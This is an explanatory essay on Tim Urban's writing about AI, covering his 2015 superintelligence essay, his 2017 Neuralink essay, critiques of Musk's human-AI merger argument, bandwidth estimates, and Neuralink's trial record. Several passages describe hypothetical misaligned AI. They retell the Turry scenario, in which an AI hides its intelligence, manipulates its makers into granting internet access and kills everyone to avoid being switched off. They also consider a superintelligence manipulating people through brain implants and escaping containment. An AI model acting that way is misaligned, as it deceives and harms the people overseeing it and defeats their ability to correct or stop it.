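# Tim Urban on AI after 2015: the Neuralink essay and his later remarks

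## What had Urban written about AI by 2015, and how did the Neuralink essay come about?

Tim Urban writes Wait But Why, a blog of very long explanatory essays that he illustrates with stick figures. He founded it with Andrew Finn in 2013. Readers had opened his posts on AI, Elon Musk and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien life) millions of times by January 2018, when the start-up investor Y Combinator (2018) interviewed him for its podcast. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, named Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as fans of the blog.

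In January 2015 Urban published a two-part introduction to the possibility of machines much smarter than people. In April 2017 he published a much longer piece about Neuralink, Musk's new brain-implant company, which set out Musk's case that people should merge with AI to avoid being at its mercy. Urban wrote the 2015 essay as an outsider learning about the field, but Musk was one of his main sources for the 2017 essay. That difference matters when judging what Urban himself thinks about AI.

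### The 2015 essay

The first part of *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), "The Road to Superintelligence", came out on 22 January 2015. In a note at the top, Urban wrote that it had taken him three weeks because he could not believe what he was reading, and that AI was "by far THE most important topic for our future". He published the second part, "Our Immortality or Extinction", on 27 January.

Urban sorts AI into three levels. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or planning a driving route, and was already everywhere in 2015. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, in his words, "at least as intellectually capable as a human, across the board". Superintelligence is far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Urban insisted that this meant more than speed. A chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster would still not understand that people build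 skyscrapers, and he thought a superintelligent machine would likewise have thoughts that we could not understand.

To explain why any of this might happen soon, Urban borrowed the Law of Accelerating Returns from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. It holds that societies with better technology invent faster, so the pace of invention keeps rising. Urban illustrated this with a man from 1750 who travels by time machine to 2015 and might die of shock. To shock someone else as badly, the man would have to bring a person from about 12,000 BC to 1750, and that person would have to go back more than 100,000 years to find someone who would be as shocked by 12,000 BC.

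The essay becomes frightening when it moves from AGI to superintelligence. Urban argued that if a system of roughly human ability has the goal of improving its own intelligence, each improvement makes it better at making the next one. The leaps get bigger and come faster, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, highlighted the most extreme illustration. A computer takes decades to reach the understanding of a four-year-old. Within an hour it produces the theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, and 90 minutes after that it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Urban presented this as a possibility, not a forecast.

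Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, went through both parts almost line by line that May. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people want. He was a sympathetic reader and agreed with most of it. But he pointed out that economists and technologists dispute the claim of ever-faster progress outside information technology, and that only a minority of experts expected a very quick jump from AGI to superintelligence. He also thought the 90-minute story neglected how much of learning is waiting for the world to respond, since even a one-second experiment is slow to a fast enough mind. He was most critical of Urban's neuroscience. Urban had written that scientists had recently emulated a flatworm's brain ("No we haven't", Muehlhauser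 replied), and had repeated optimistic estimates that they could reverse-engineer the human brain by 2030, which Muehlhauser suspected almost no neuroscientist believed.

### The dates

For timing, Urban relied mostly on a 2013 survey by Vincent Müller and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. At a series of conferences, Müller and Bostrom asked hundreds of experts to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Urban also cited Kurzweil's dates and a poll that the author James Barrat took at a conference on AGI.

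| Forecast, as Urban gave it in 2015 | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey (medians) | 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 | 10% chance within 2 years of AGI, 75% within 30 |
| Urban's estimate from that survey | 2040 | 2060 |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | 2045 |
| Barrat's poll | by 2030: 42% of respondents; by 2050: a further 25%; never: 2% | not asked |

Urban calculated the 2060 figure himself. For "ballpark purposes", he guessed that the median expert would have given even odds of superintelligence within about 20 years of AGI (a straight line between the two survey answers gives 19), and he added those 20 years to 2040. But the sum of two medians is not generally the median of the total, and the 2040 date was itself shaky. Muehlhauser noted that the date came from pooling several groups, including many people who were not AI scientists, and that the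 most-cited living AI researchers had given 2050.

On average, the respondents gave a 52% chance that AGI's effect on humanity would be good or extremely good, and a 31% chance that it would be bad or extremely bad.

### Confident Corner and Anxious Avenue

Urban estimated that over three quarters of the experts fell into two groups, and he drew both on a map. He relied on Kurzweil to explain "Confident Corner", the group that expects superintelligence to end disease, hunger and even ageing. Urban noticed that Kurzweil's 700-page book on the subject has around 20 pages on the dangers. Kurzweil was calm because he thought the new intelligence would be inside our bodies and brains, and so "will reflect our values because it will be us". Urban wrote that the worried thinkers did not accept this "brush-off", and he listed Musk among the worried. Two years later, Urban devoted his longest essay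 on the subject to Musk's version of Kurzweil's idea.

The residents of "Anxious Avenue", Bostrom among them, think that very good and very bad outcomes are both plausible. They fear existential risk, meaning that humanity could go extinct or have its prospects permanently ruined. Urban was careful to distinguish this from films about evil robots. His example was Turry, a machine without malice whose makers program it to write a friendly marketing note as often and as well as it can. Turry improves itself but keeps the same goal, because on Bostrom's view any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. But people could switch Turry off, which would stop the notes, and they are also made of atoms it could use. So Turry hides its intelligence, persuades its makers to give it an hour of internet access, and kills everyone a month later.

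Urban then added that companies and governments are racing to reach AGI first, and that they tend to give early systems a crude goal and leave safety for later. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might be able to suppress every rival permanently, in which case whoever builds it gets only one try.

On Wait But Why, Urban stated some of the anxious camp's conclusions in his own voice. He called any attempt to contain a superintelligence "laughable", but thought that enough smart people with enough foresight "might be able to figure out" how to build a safe one. He gave no probability of disaster. Of Kurzweil he wrote, "I badly want him to be right." At the end of the essay, he wanted humanity "to take our time and be incredibly cautious about AI", but then he thought about not dying, and what a bummer it would be if people cured death just after he died. "Lotta this flip-flopping going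 on in my head the last month," he wrote. His one firm request was that everybody think and talk about the subject more. He agreed with the anxious camp about what people should do but shared Kurzweil's hopes, a less settled position than one would expect from the essay's reputation as a warning.

Urban's *The AI Revolution* still became a standard introduction. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, recommended it for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI, as "a perfect primer for the layperson". BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, has recorded an audio reading of it.

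### The making of the Neuralink essay

Musk liked the blog and invited Urban to write about Musk's companies. Urban then wrote long essays on Tesla and SpaceX, and Muehlhauser was already pointing readers to the "ongoing series about Elon Musk" in May 2015. Urban later added a link at the end of the AI essay to his SpaceX post, which he said "reframed my mental picture of the future". When the Neuralink essay appeared in April 2017, Urban had been writing about Musk's plans, with Musk's help, for about two years.

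Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* begins with a phone call, which Urban draws as a cartoon and admits may not have gone quite as drawn. The essay appeared on 20 April 2017, and he says he was writing six weeks after he first learned of the company, so he must have known of it by about the second week of March, before the news broke late that month. He flew to San Francisco to meet half of the founding team, and met the others one by one over the following weeks. He also talked at length with Musk, mostly about the far future. Outside the company, he consulted Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist friend who works on brain interfaces, and Ramez Naam, who writes novels about them.

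The essay has six parts. "The Human Colossus" is a history of human knowledge from the first nervous systems to the internet. "The Brain" covers anatomy and neurons. "Brain-Machine Interfaces" surveys devices that connect the nervous system to a computer by recording from it or stimulating it, from hearing implants to systems that let paralysed people move a cursor by thought. "Neuralink's Challenge" describes the engineering obstacles. "The Wizard Era" imagines life with a whole-brain interface, which Urban calls a wizard hat. This hypothetical device would let nearly all the brain's neurons exchange signals with computers. "The Great Merger" gives Musk's reason for wanting such a device, which concerns AI.

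These parts are connected by the Human Colossus, Urban's name for humanity as one collective intelligence. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so each generation started from a higher "knowledge tower" than the last. Writing preserved the tower, and printing spread it until, in Urban's account, the species worked like a single organism with individual brains as its nerves and muscle fibres. Cities helped by multiplying the possible conversations. Urban credits this to Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value grows with the square of its number of users, but his own figures grow much faster. He counts every possible group of two or more people, which gives 4 groups among three people, 26 among five and 1,048,555 among twenty. These counts follow the formula 2ⁿ − n − 1, which belongs to a different rule, usually credited to the computer scientist David Reed.

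Urban also writes that, just as a person's core motivation is to pass on genes, economic forces make the Colossus want to create value, and therefore to invent. In his account, it has handed physical work to machines, then memory and calculation to computers. Thinking remains, and he describes the Colossus as "determined to find out" what happens when computers can do that too.

In "Neuralink's Challenge" the same drive explains Musk's method. The Colossus will pursue a goal only if there is money in it, so Musk looks for the one engineering breakthrough that would make an industry profitable and lets the rest of the world do the work. The same drive thus produces both AI and brain implants, and neither looks like something people could decide against. In 2015 Urban had also doubted that anyone could stop the race, but he had wanted it to go slowly. That is harder to hope for if the Colossus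 always wants new technology. Urban never argues much of this outright, but his metaphor implies it.

### What the access bought

Access gave Urban material that nobody else had. The day after the essay was published, *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers* (Toh, 2017), written with Reuters, reported Musk's remarks to Urban as business news, including a target of about four years for a first medical product. The cultural critic Virginia Heffernan called the essay an "amazing explainer" in a conversation published by Heleo. Others were less impressed. Kirkpatrick (2017), under the sceptical *MIT Technology Review* headline *With Neuralink, Elon Musk promises human-to-human telepathy. Don't believe it*, described Musk as revealing his thinking "by way of blogger and cartoonist Tim Urban", which presents Urban as more or less just relaying Musk's views.

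The sharpest attack came in May 2017 from a blogger on the philosophy of technology, who found Urban's musings about technology's promise glib and badly informed. That seems unfair to his discussion of the engineering. Urban explained how little anyone knows about the brain's inner workings, how brain tissue scars around implants, and how no one could yet decode a million neurons at once, and then remarked, "How easy does colonizing Mars seem right now." The charge better fits his response to these obstacles, which could be used to defend any invention, including ones that never get built. He wrote that the telephone and the moon landing must once have looked impossible too, and that people "always underestimate the Human Colossus".

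For the far future, Urban relied on Musk, Musk's employees, Cerf and Naam, all of whom had chosen to build brain interfaces or write about them. He warned that some of the predictions were "sure to be way off the mark", and he set Musk's words apart as long quotations. But between the quotations it is often hard to tell whose views he is giving. For example, he introduces the claim that anyone with a smartphone is already a cyborg as Musk's, explains it sympathetically, and a few paragraphs later writes "we *are* cyborgs" without attribution.

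## Why would a brain implant make AI less dangerous?

Musk argues that AI is less likely to turn on people if it is part of them. In the last part of *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, Urban explains the plan through Lincoln's phrase "government of the people, by the people, for the people." Musk had co-founded OpenAI, an AI laboratory, so that people in general would build AI and benefit from it. Neuralink would make AI "of the people" by joining it to their brains.

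Neither Urban nor Musk sets out the argument formally, but it depends on the six premises below. The weakest step is from a fast connection with AI to a shared purpose.

### 1. AI will far surpass people, and nobody will stop it

In a 2015 interview, Urban asked Musk whether he would ever help build superintelligence. Musk said, "My honest opinion is that we shouldn't build it." Urban remarked that making something smarter than yourself seemed a basic Darwinian error, a phrase he had taken from Bostrom. Musk replied that humanity would collectively win the Darwin Award, the joke prize for people who remove themselves from the gene pool. By 2017, Musk had given up on warnings, which were "clearly having no impact", and had decided he would have to help develop AI in a good way. He had already changed course by December 2015, when he helped found OpenAI.

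Musk's evidence that AI will surpass people comes from games. Google's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, and about a year later it was beating the best players every time. Musk ranked games by their degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent choices open to a player. Go has more than chess, the video game Dota 2 has far more than Go, and reality has the most. He expected AI to keep mastering tasks with more degrees of freedom. This is a reasonable argument about where AI is heading, but it includes no dates.

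The claim that nobody will stop AI has weaker support. It rests on Musk's failure to persuade people and Urban's view that the Human Colossus responds only to profit. Urban allows that people might change course if the danger were right in front of them, but he thinks that normally happens too late. He doesn't ask whether the danger from AI might become visible sooner. The claim is also partly self-fulfilling, because everyone who decides that AI is unstoppable and joins in to steer it adds another builder to the race.

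### 2. Either a few people will monopolise AI, or it will escape control

Musk names both dangers. Urban spends more time on the second, which he suspects is much worse. He compares it to how people treat animals. We harm other species mostly because they are in our way or useful to us, not because we hate them, and we can do so much harm because we are more intelligent.

Musk also describes a third outcome, which he doesn't list as a danger. People might be left behind as "effectively useless or like a pet", such as a house cat, which he added would be a good outcome. Even with a kind owner, a house cat has no say in what the household does. This seems to be the worry that the merger addresses most directly, which may be part of its appeal for Musk. Whether the merger would give people any more say depends on how much of the thinking they would still do, and that depends partly on bandwidth,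 the amount of information a channel carries per second.

### 3. Spreading AI widely prevents a monopoly

Urban compares advanced AI to a magic wand whose owner can stop anyone else from making one. In 2017, OpenAI described itself as a non-profit seeking a path to safe AGI. Urban understood its plan to be publishing its breakthroughs, so that when somebody finished the first wand, thousands of others would be nearly done. Musk made the same point about Superman, saying there is no problem if everyone comes from Krypton, but a lone Superman with Hitler's personality is a disaster.

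This works if the Supermen are about equally strong and can block one another's attacks, but not if attacking is much easier than defending. Earlier in the essay, Urban mentions nuclear bombs and bioweapons as products of scientific progress, and few people would feel safer if every household had one. He calls it "a serious concern" that bad people could use OpenAI's published work. He thinks the competition is worth that risk, but he never tries to weigh the two.

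Spreading AI could also increase the other danger, that a system escapes control. Suppose, for illustration, that each powerful system independently has a 1% chance of escaping. With a hundred systems, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Urban would answer that one escaped system matters less when many others, with varied goals, can hold it in check. That is plausible if no system gets far ahead of the others, but his 2015 essay was largely about an intelligence explosion, in which one system does get far ahead.

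### 4. The more separate AI is from people, the likelier it is to turn on them

Musk told Urban that a person with a phone is "moving two thumbs very slowly", so slowly that AI is "just going to go by itself" rather than wait. He thought that the more AI is "other", the more likely it is to turn on us, and that the faster link provided by a brain implant would make it less "other".

An AI can be "separate" from people because they communicate with it slowly or because its goals differ from theirs. Musk moves from one meaning to the other without showing that they go together. Turry, the note-writing machine in Urban's 2015 essay, killed everyone because its goal was incompatible with their survival. Faster communication with its makers would not have changed that goal, and would have given Turry more chances to deceive them.

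A faster link would still help with an AI that was trying to do what people wanted but had misunderstood them, because they could give fuller instructions and notice and correct mistakes sooner. It would not give an AI that goal in the first place. Musk asked how anyone could ensure that separate and vastly more intelligent AIs don't have goals "contrary to the best interests of humanity". That is the alignment problem, and his answer is that under "tight symbiosis" the AI would be you. So the case for the implant depends on whether it could make that true in a sense that includes the AI's goals.

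### 5. A whole-brain interface would make AI part of the person

Musk calls the result a digital tertiary layer. He counts the limbic system, which handles emotion and drives, as the brain's first layer and the cortex, which handles reasoning, as its second. Computing would be the third. He thinks people already have a weak version of it in their phones and laptops, and that it mainly lacks a fast connection to the brain.

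In the full version, the implant would connect each person to a customised AI in the cloud, and the person would experience its ideas as their own. Someone whose AI solved a problem would say "Aha! I got it", much as a hungry person says "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". Disagreeing with the AI would feel like being undecided. Musk says the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex now relates to the limbic system.

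The analogy gives Musk some support. The cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system but has not got rid of it, and people use much of their intelligence to get food, comfort and company. If AI treated our reasoning selves as well as that, we might have little to complain about. But the two layers evolved together in one body and die with it, whereas an AI in the cloud could outlive its user. The AI would therefore lack the shared fate that gives the cortex a reason, if "reason" is the right word, to look after the limbic system.

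Urban also describes conflict between the two layers, as when the limbic system pushes a person towards a ninth sweet in a row against the prefrontal cortex's judgement. Cerf, his neuroscientist friend, hoped that an implant would resolve this conflict by giving people the pleasure of chocolate cake while they ate something healthy. That would favour the cortex, but in Musk's analogy our reasoning selves take the limbic system's place. The AI becomes the more intelligent layer, which decides what is good for us and gives us the feeling of having got what we wanted.

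#### How much faster could the link be?

Musk told Urban that a direct neural interface should improve on thumb typing "by many orders of magnitude". That claim can be checked against the essay's figure for human thought, 30 bits per second, which comes from a graph by Cerf.

The method comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), in which two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology review a century of measurements. They count a word as five characters and a character as about one bit, because English is so predictable that each new letter adds little information. Someone who types 36 words a minute with two thumbs therefore produces 36 × 5 ÷ 60 = 3 characters a second, or about 3 bits per second. If thought runs at 30 bits per second and an implant transmits all of it, the person communicates ten times faster, a gain of one order of magnitude.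 A thousandfold gain would require thought to run at 3,000 bits per second, a hundred times the essay's figure.

| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Bits per second | Largest gain if thought runs at 30 bits/s | Largest gain if thought runs at 10 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb typing (assumed speed) | 36 | 3 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 | 3 times | none |
| Speaking at a comfortable pace | 160 | 13 | 2.3 times | none |

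The assumption of one bit per character is generous to Musk. If each character counted as five bits, as though 32 keys were equally likely, thumb typing would deliver 15 bits per second and the gain would fall to a factor of two. Most of the gain is also available without surgery, since speaking into a phone is already more than four times faster than typing with thumbs.

The last column uses Zheng and Meister's estimate that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second. They looked for tasks in which finger speed could not be the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One record-holder needed about 5.5 seconds to take in a cube with roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, which is 11.8 bits per second. A champion at memorising binary digits managed about 5 bits per second, and a champion at memorising packs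 of cards about 18. The estimate of 10 is a round number, and some other rates on their list are higher, including 39 for speech in a study of 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, but all are far below thousands of bits per second.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that our inner life is far richer than anything we can say. In any given second we could have any one of about a thousand thoughts, so it feels as though we could have them all at once, but we have them one at a time. The paper predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggests that he could just use a telephone.

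#### Replies to the 10-bit estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would make the rate "vastly higher". In 2025 he and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. But Sauerbrei had told the newspaper that the case was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories, which are what matter for the link Musk hopes to build between people and AI.

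Matt Angle defends fast implants in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. His company, Paradromics, makes implants, so his concessions are more telling. He accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits per second and jokes that a whole-brain interface could send everything a person wants to do through a modem from 1959. He argues that the extra electrodes are still useful, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He also argues that people want to see and move for themselves, and that no sighted person would swap their vision for a spoken description. These are good reasons to build implants for patients, but they don't support the idea that slow typing holds people back and a faster link would let them keep up with AI.

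Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is a little more open to Musk's view. All the existing measurements come from people using natural bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Jiang doubts that such a stream would be orders of magnitude faster, partly because brain rhythms kept much the same frequencies while mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution. That may be because the brain has to coordinate its timing with muscles.

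An implant could also get more out of the brain by recording things the person never chose to express. Jiang lists emotions, fatigue, error signals, and actions that the brain prepares and then cancels. An AI with access to this data might learn much more about what people want than it could from their instructions. This is probably the best argument that bandwidth helps with alignment, but an AI could know what people want without caring about it.

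A faster link also conflicts with something Musk promised. When Urban asked whether everyone would be able to know what he was thinking, Musk assured him that "you would have to will it". That limits the link to the speed at which people decide what to send. The link could be much faster if the AI received everything else too, but then it would be acting on urges and half-formed ideas that nobody approved. It is hard to see how that keeps AI under the control of the human will.

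Before Neuralink existed, Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that healthy people could get most of the benefits of a brain implant by using their eyes and hands with a computer outside the body, at far less risk and expense. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of the book, called his dismissal of the cyborg route possibly "too hasty". But the measurements of human speed have since strengthened his point. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second, while a reader takes in fewer than 50.

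#### An implant that writes to the brain

For an AI's ideas to feel like one's own, the implant has to put information into the brain as well as take it out. Urban warns, in what he calls the scariest paragraph of *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, that a hacker could use this to change someone's thoughts, vote or identity without the victim knowing. In his worst case, a terrorist group makes millions of people want to join it.

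Urban gives that warning when he describes everyday life with implants, but he does not return to it when he explains how implants would protect people from AI. Yet a misaligned superintelligence would be the most capable hacker. Turry had to persuade its makers to give it an hour of internet access, and a connection to their brains could have let it make them want to. Urban's answer to human hackers is that good people, who far outnumber them, will fight back and that a huge "brain security" industry will develop. That is a fair answer when attackers and defenders are about equally clever, but a superintelligence would be much cleverer than the people defending against it, and Urban himself had called the idea of containing one laughable in 2015.

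Musk's picture of the merger makes this worse. If the AI's ideas feel exactly like the person's own, the person loses the usual way of detecting manipulation, which is noticing that somebody else is talking. And if the AI can change what people want, the person and the AI could agree perfectly because the AI has changed the person.

Some of the technology already exists. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes implants that turn brain activity into conversation, and others that adjust their stimulation in real time in response to brain signals in people with Parkinson's disease. These devices do specific medical jobs and are very far from rewriting anyone's opinions. A device that could only read brain activity would avoid most of the danger, but it would be something like a very good keyboard, and Musk wants much more than that.

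### 6. The merger must come before superintelligence gets too far ahead

Musk told Urban that "the pace of progress in this direction matters a lot", because he didn't want digital superintelligence to get far ahead before people could merge with it. He had ruled out genetics as too slow, since a child takes twenty years to grow up. If the other premises hold, his concern about speed is sensible, because an implant that arrives after an AI has escaped control is no protection.

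But the merger conflicts with the rest of the plan. Publishing AI breakthroughs helps everyone build AI faster, while the merger requires implants to be ready before advanced AI arrives. The implant also depends on AI progress, since Urban expects decoding millions of neurons to require a big leap in machine learning. Implants could even speed up AI development. According to Reason, Bostrom acknowledged that making people smarter might hasten machine superintelligence.

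The race would continue even after people had merged with AI. Zheng and Meister mention tournaments of the video game StarCraft in which AI players may face people only if the organisers slow them down to a human rate of action. A merged AI that waits for its human's decisions would be similarly slowed, putting it behind its unmerged rivals. If the Human Colossus favours whatever creates value fastest, as Urban believes, there will be constant pressure to let the AI act without waiting for human decisions.

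Urban himself raised part of this problem with Musk, pointing out that even with a whole-brain interface, a person would think vastly more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve everything. "But is it directionally correct? Yes," he said, and asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

Suppose a computer can exchange a billion bits per second. Raising a person's rate from 3 bits per second to 30 would reduce the computer's advantage from about 330 million times to about 33 million. That is an improvement, but it is hard to believe that an AI willing to abandon its human partner at the first ratio would stay at the second. Other approaches include working on AI's goals directly or building it more slowly, as Urban had wanted in 2015. And if an implant gives a misaligned AI a way into people's heads, more bandwidth might not even be a step in the right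 direction.

McConaghy makes a more recent case for implants, with a different purpose, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a set of slides subtitled "From AI risk to bci/acc". The slides start from the market forces that keep increasing the computing power behind AI, and set out two routes, one from AI to superintelligent AI and one from people to superintelligent people. Unlike in Musk's version, people who could match AI would not need to rely on its loyalty. But this requires much more than a fast link. If thinking itself is the slow part, somebody would have to speed it up, and Angle remarks, half in jest, that our thinking may be the best candidate for replacement. It is not obvious that the person would survive the replacement in any sense they cared about.

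### Urban's own verdict in 2017

Urban did not claim to be convinced, and wrote that he was still torn between the hopeful and the worried camps of his 2015 essay. Since nobody knew which camp was right, he thought it rational to plan for the worst and do whatever might improve the odds. He also wrote that it "makes intuitive sense" that joining people with AI would help protect the species, mainly because millions of people would each control a small piece of the world's AI power.

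Urban found the idea of being AI harder to grasp. One night, while rereading Musk's quotes, he felt he suddenly understood it. The next day he tried to explain it to a friend and left them both confused. After that his understanding came and went, and he compared it to the brief moments when relativity seems intuitive. When Musk talked about the idea with conviction, Urban was "somewhere in between deeply believing it myself and taking his word for it".

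Urban jokingly explained that he leaned toward Musk's view because Musk "knows how to colonize Mars" and had probably found space-time intuitive at the age of seven. He gave no other reason for believing the part he could not follow. He ended by saying that part of him believed in this future and part of him refused to, and that he would rather watch from the audience and root for the good guys.

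## Have the essay's forecasts come true?

Urban leaned towards Musk's view largely because he trusted Musk's judgement about technology. Nearly ten years later, that judgement can be checked against the essay's forecasts. So far Musk has been right about the direction of AI but expected implants much too soon. That is a problem for his plan, which needs implants to be ready before superintelligence gets far ahead.

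The due dates below count from April 2017. Urban passed on most of these forecasts from other people, and several have no date.

| Forecast in the essay | Made by | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink sells a product for severe brain injuries | Musk | about 2021 | Missed; Neuralink has nothing on sale |
| People without disabilities can use the implants | Musk | 2025 to 2027 | Not yet, with a few months left |
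| People without disabilities begin to have implants | Ramez Naam | perhaps 2067 | Open |
| "Some progress" towards thinking things to computers | Mark Zuckerberg | 2042 | True, and arguably true in 2017 |
| Urban has a whole-brain interface | an unnamed neuroscientist | Urban's lifetime | Open |
| Disabled people benefit first | Urban | none | True |
| Americans come to accept brain implants | Urban | none | Yes for treating paralysis; no sign of it for healthy people |
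| AI wins at games such as Dota 2 | Musk | none | True in 2019 |
| AI surpasses human intelligence "by a lot" | Musk | none | True of some tasks, open in general |

### Musk's two dates

Musk told Urban that Neuralink was "aiming to bring something to market" in about four years. Four years later, Neuralink had not yet put an implant in a person. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the first human trial only in May 2023 (Kopytoff, 2023, *Elon Musk's futuristic brain-chip startup Neuralink gets FDA approval for human testing*). The first operation followed in January 2024.

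Neuralink's product is already more than five years late. In November 2026 the FDA let the company start LINK, a pivotal trial, which is a late-stage trial whose results can be used to seek permission to sell a product. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this is not approval of the implant, and that Neuralink has not announced how many people will take part or how long the trial will last.

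The product also differs from the one Musk expected. He thought the implant would first be used to repair brain damage in people who had lost some mental ability after a stroke or tumour surgery. Neuralink's participants have spinal cord injuries or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and the implant detects the movements they intend to make. This is easier than repairing such damage because scientists have mapped the motor cortex better than almost any other part of the brain.

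Musk's second estimate was that people with no disability could use the technology in 8 to 10 years, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. Those conditions were fair, but it was foreseeable in 2017 that regulators would be slow to approve brain surgery on healthy people. GeekWire called the estimate "characteristically overoptimistic" at the time. International Business Times UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026) quotes Musk predicting in January 2026, within the period he had given, that implants would augment human abilities "at some point".

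Naam's guess of 50 years looks better, though a 50-year forecast is hard to disprove in its first ten years. Zuckerberg's forecast was almost certain to be right, since the essay describes paralysed people moving cursors by thought.

Some of the essay's engineering predictions were largely right. Urban wrote that Neuralink would have to get rid of the wire coming out of patients' heads, and its implant is wireless. Musk wanted a machine that could do the operation as automatically as laser eye surgery, and Neuralink's R1 robot now inserts the electrode threads. But somebody still has to make a hole in the patient's skull, and Urban thought implants would not "sweep the world" until that changed.

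### Public opinion

Urban predicted that Americans would change their minds about brain implants once they learned about them. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey he cited found that 69% of Americans were worried about chips that would improve healthy people's thinking, and 68% were worried about gene editing. As precedents, he cited pacemakers and organ transplants, which people had grown used to, and laser eye surgery, which by his figures had gone from 20,000 patients a year to 2 million in two decades.

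Pacemakers and transplants treat illness, whereas Pew asked about enhancement. Laser eye surgery is the better comparison, but it takes minutes and leaves nothing in the body.

In its next survey, published in 2022, Pew asked about the two uses separately. It found that 77% of Americans favoured chips that would help paralysed people move. Only 13% thought it would be good for society if people widely used chips to think faster, and 56% thought it would be bad. The share who would want such a chip themselves fell from 32% in 2016 to 20%. Pew had changed the wording, so the fall may mean little, and both surveys came before Neuralink's first human implant. Still, the figures do not show growing support among Americans for the kind of implant that the merger needs.

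### What Neuralink's implant can do

Neuralink had 21 trial participants worldwide in January 2026, up from 12 in September 2025, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials* (2026). By November it had more than 30. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* describes the British part of the programme.

Neuralink's *PRIME Study Brochure* (2023) describes an implant with 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, each thinner than a human hair. When the user tries to move, the electrodes record activity in the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns it into commands for a computer.

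The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had been using a mouth-held stick that a caregiver had to put in place and that worked only when he was sitting up. With the implant, he could play chess or Mario Kart while lying in bed. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that he used the implant for 69 hours in one week, about half for personal use.

The company measures cursor control in bits per second by having the user click one target after another on a grid. On a grid of 900 squares, for example, each correct click conveys about 9.8 bits (log₂ 900), so 8 bits per second would mean about 49 correct clicks a minute. Arbaugh scored 4.6 in his first session, which was a record for a brain implant, and later reached 8.0. Neuralink's engineers score about 10 with a mouse. Another participant passed 10 in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*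 (2026), and used the implant to feed himself with a robotic arm.

This is a great improvement for someone who cannot hold a mouse, but it is far short of the "many orders of magnitude" that Musk promised over thumb typing. Thumb typing comes to about 15 bits per second if every key is equally likely, so these users are still slower than people typing with their thumbs. The comparison slightly understates what implants in general can do, because moving a cursor is not the fastest way to get words out of a brain. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS at 62 words a minute, which is faster than thumb typing but slower than talking.

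#### The threads that came loose

About a month after Arbaugh's operation, his implant nearly stopped working. In Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*, he said that, by Neuralink's analysis, 85% of the threads had moved out of position. Neuralink first disclosed the problem in May 2024, months after detecting it, and wrote only that "a number of threads" had retracted.

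His speed fell to about 2 bits per second. Neuralink then changed the software instead of operating again. The new version relied more on the combined activity of groups of neurons, and his speed recovered to about 8 bits per second.

When surgeons operated on the second participant, Alex, they reduced the movement of his brain and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on his case reports no retraction. This was encouraging but early, since Alex had received the implant only the month before, and Arbaugh's trouble had also taken about a month to appear. Alex controlled a cursor within five minutes of connecting, and on his second day he designed a charger mount, which was then 3D-printed.

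Most of these results come from Neuralink, which chooses what to publish. It has submitted data on its first three patients to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, including safety results, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review*. The most useful thing to check independently would be how long the threads stay in place, because people who merge with AI would presumably want the connection to last.

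### How far is a million neurons?

Neuralink's team told Urban that an interface able to record a million neurons at once could change the world. In 2017 the maximum was about 500 neurons, recorded with a couple of hundred electrodes. How long it would take to get from 500 to a million depends almost entirely on how the number grows over time.

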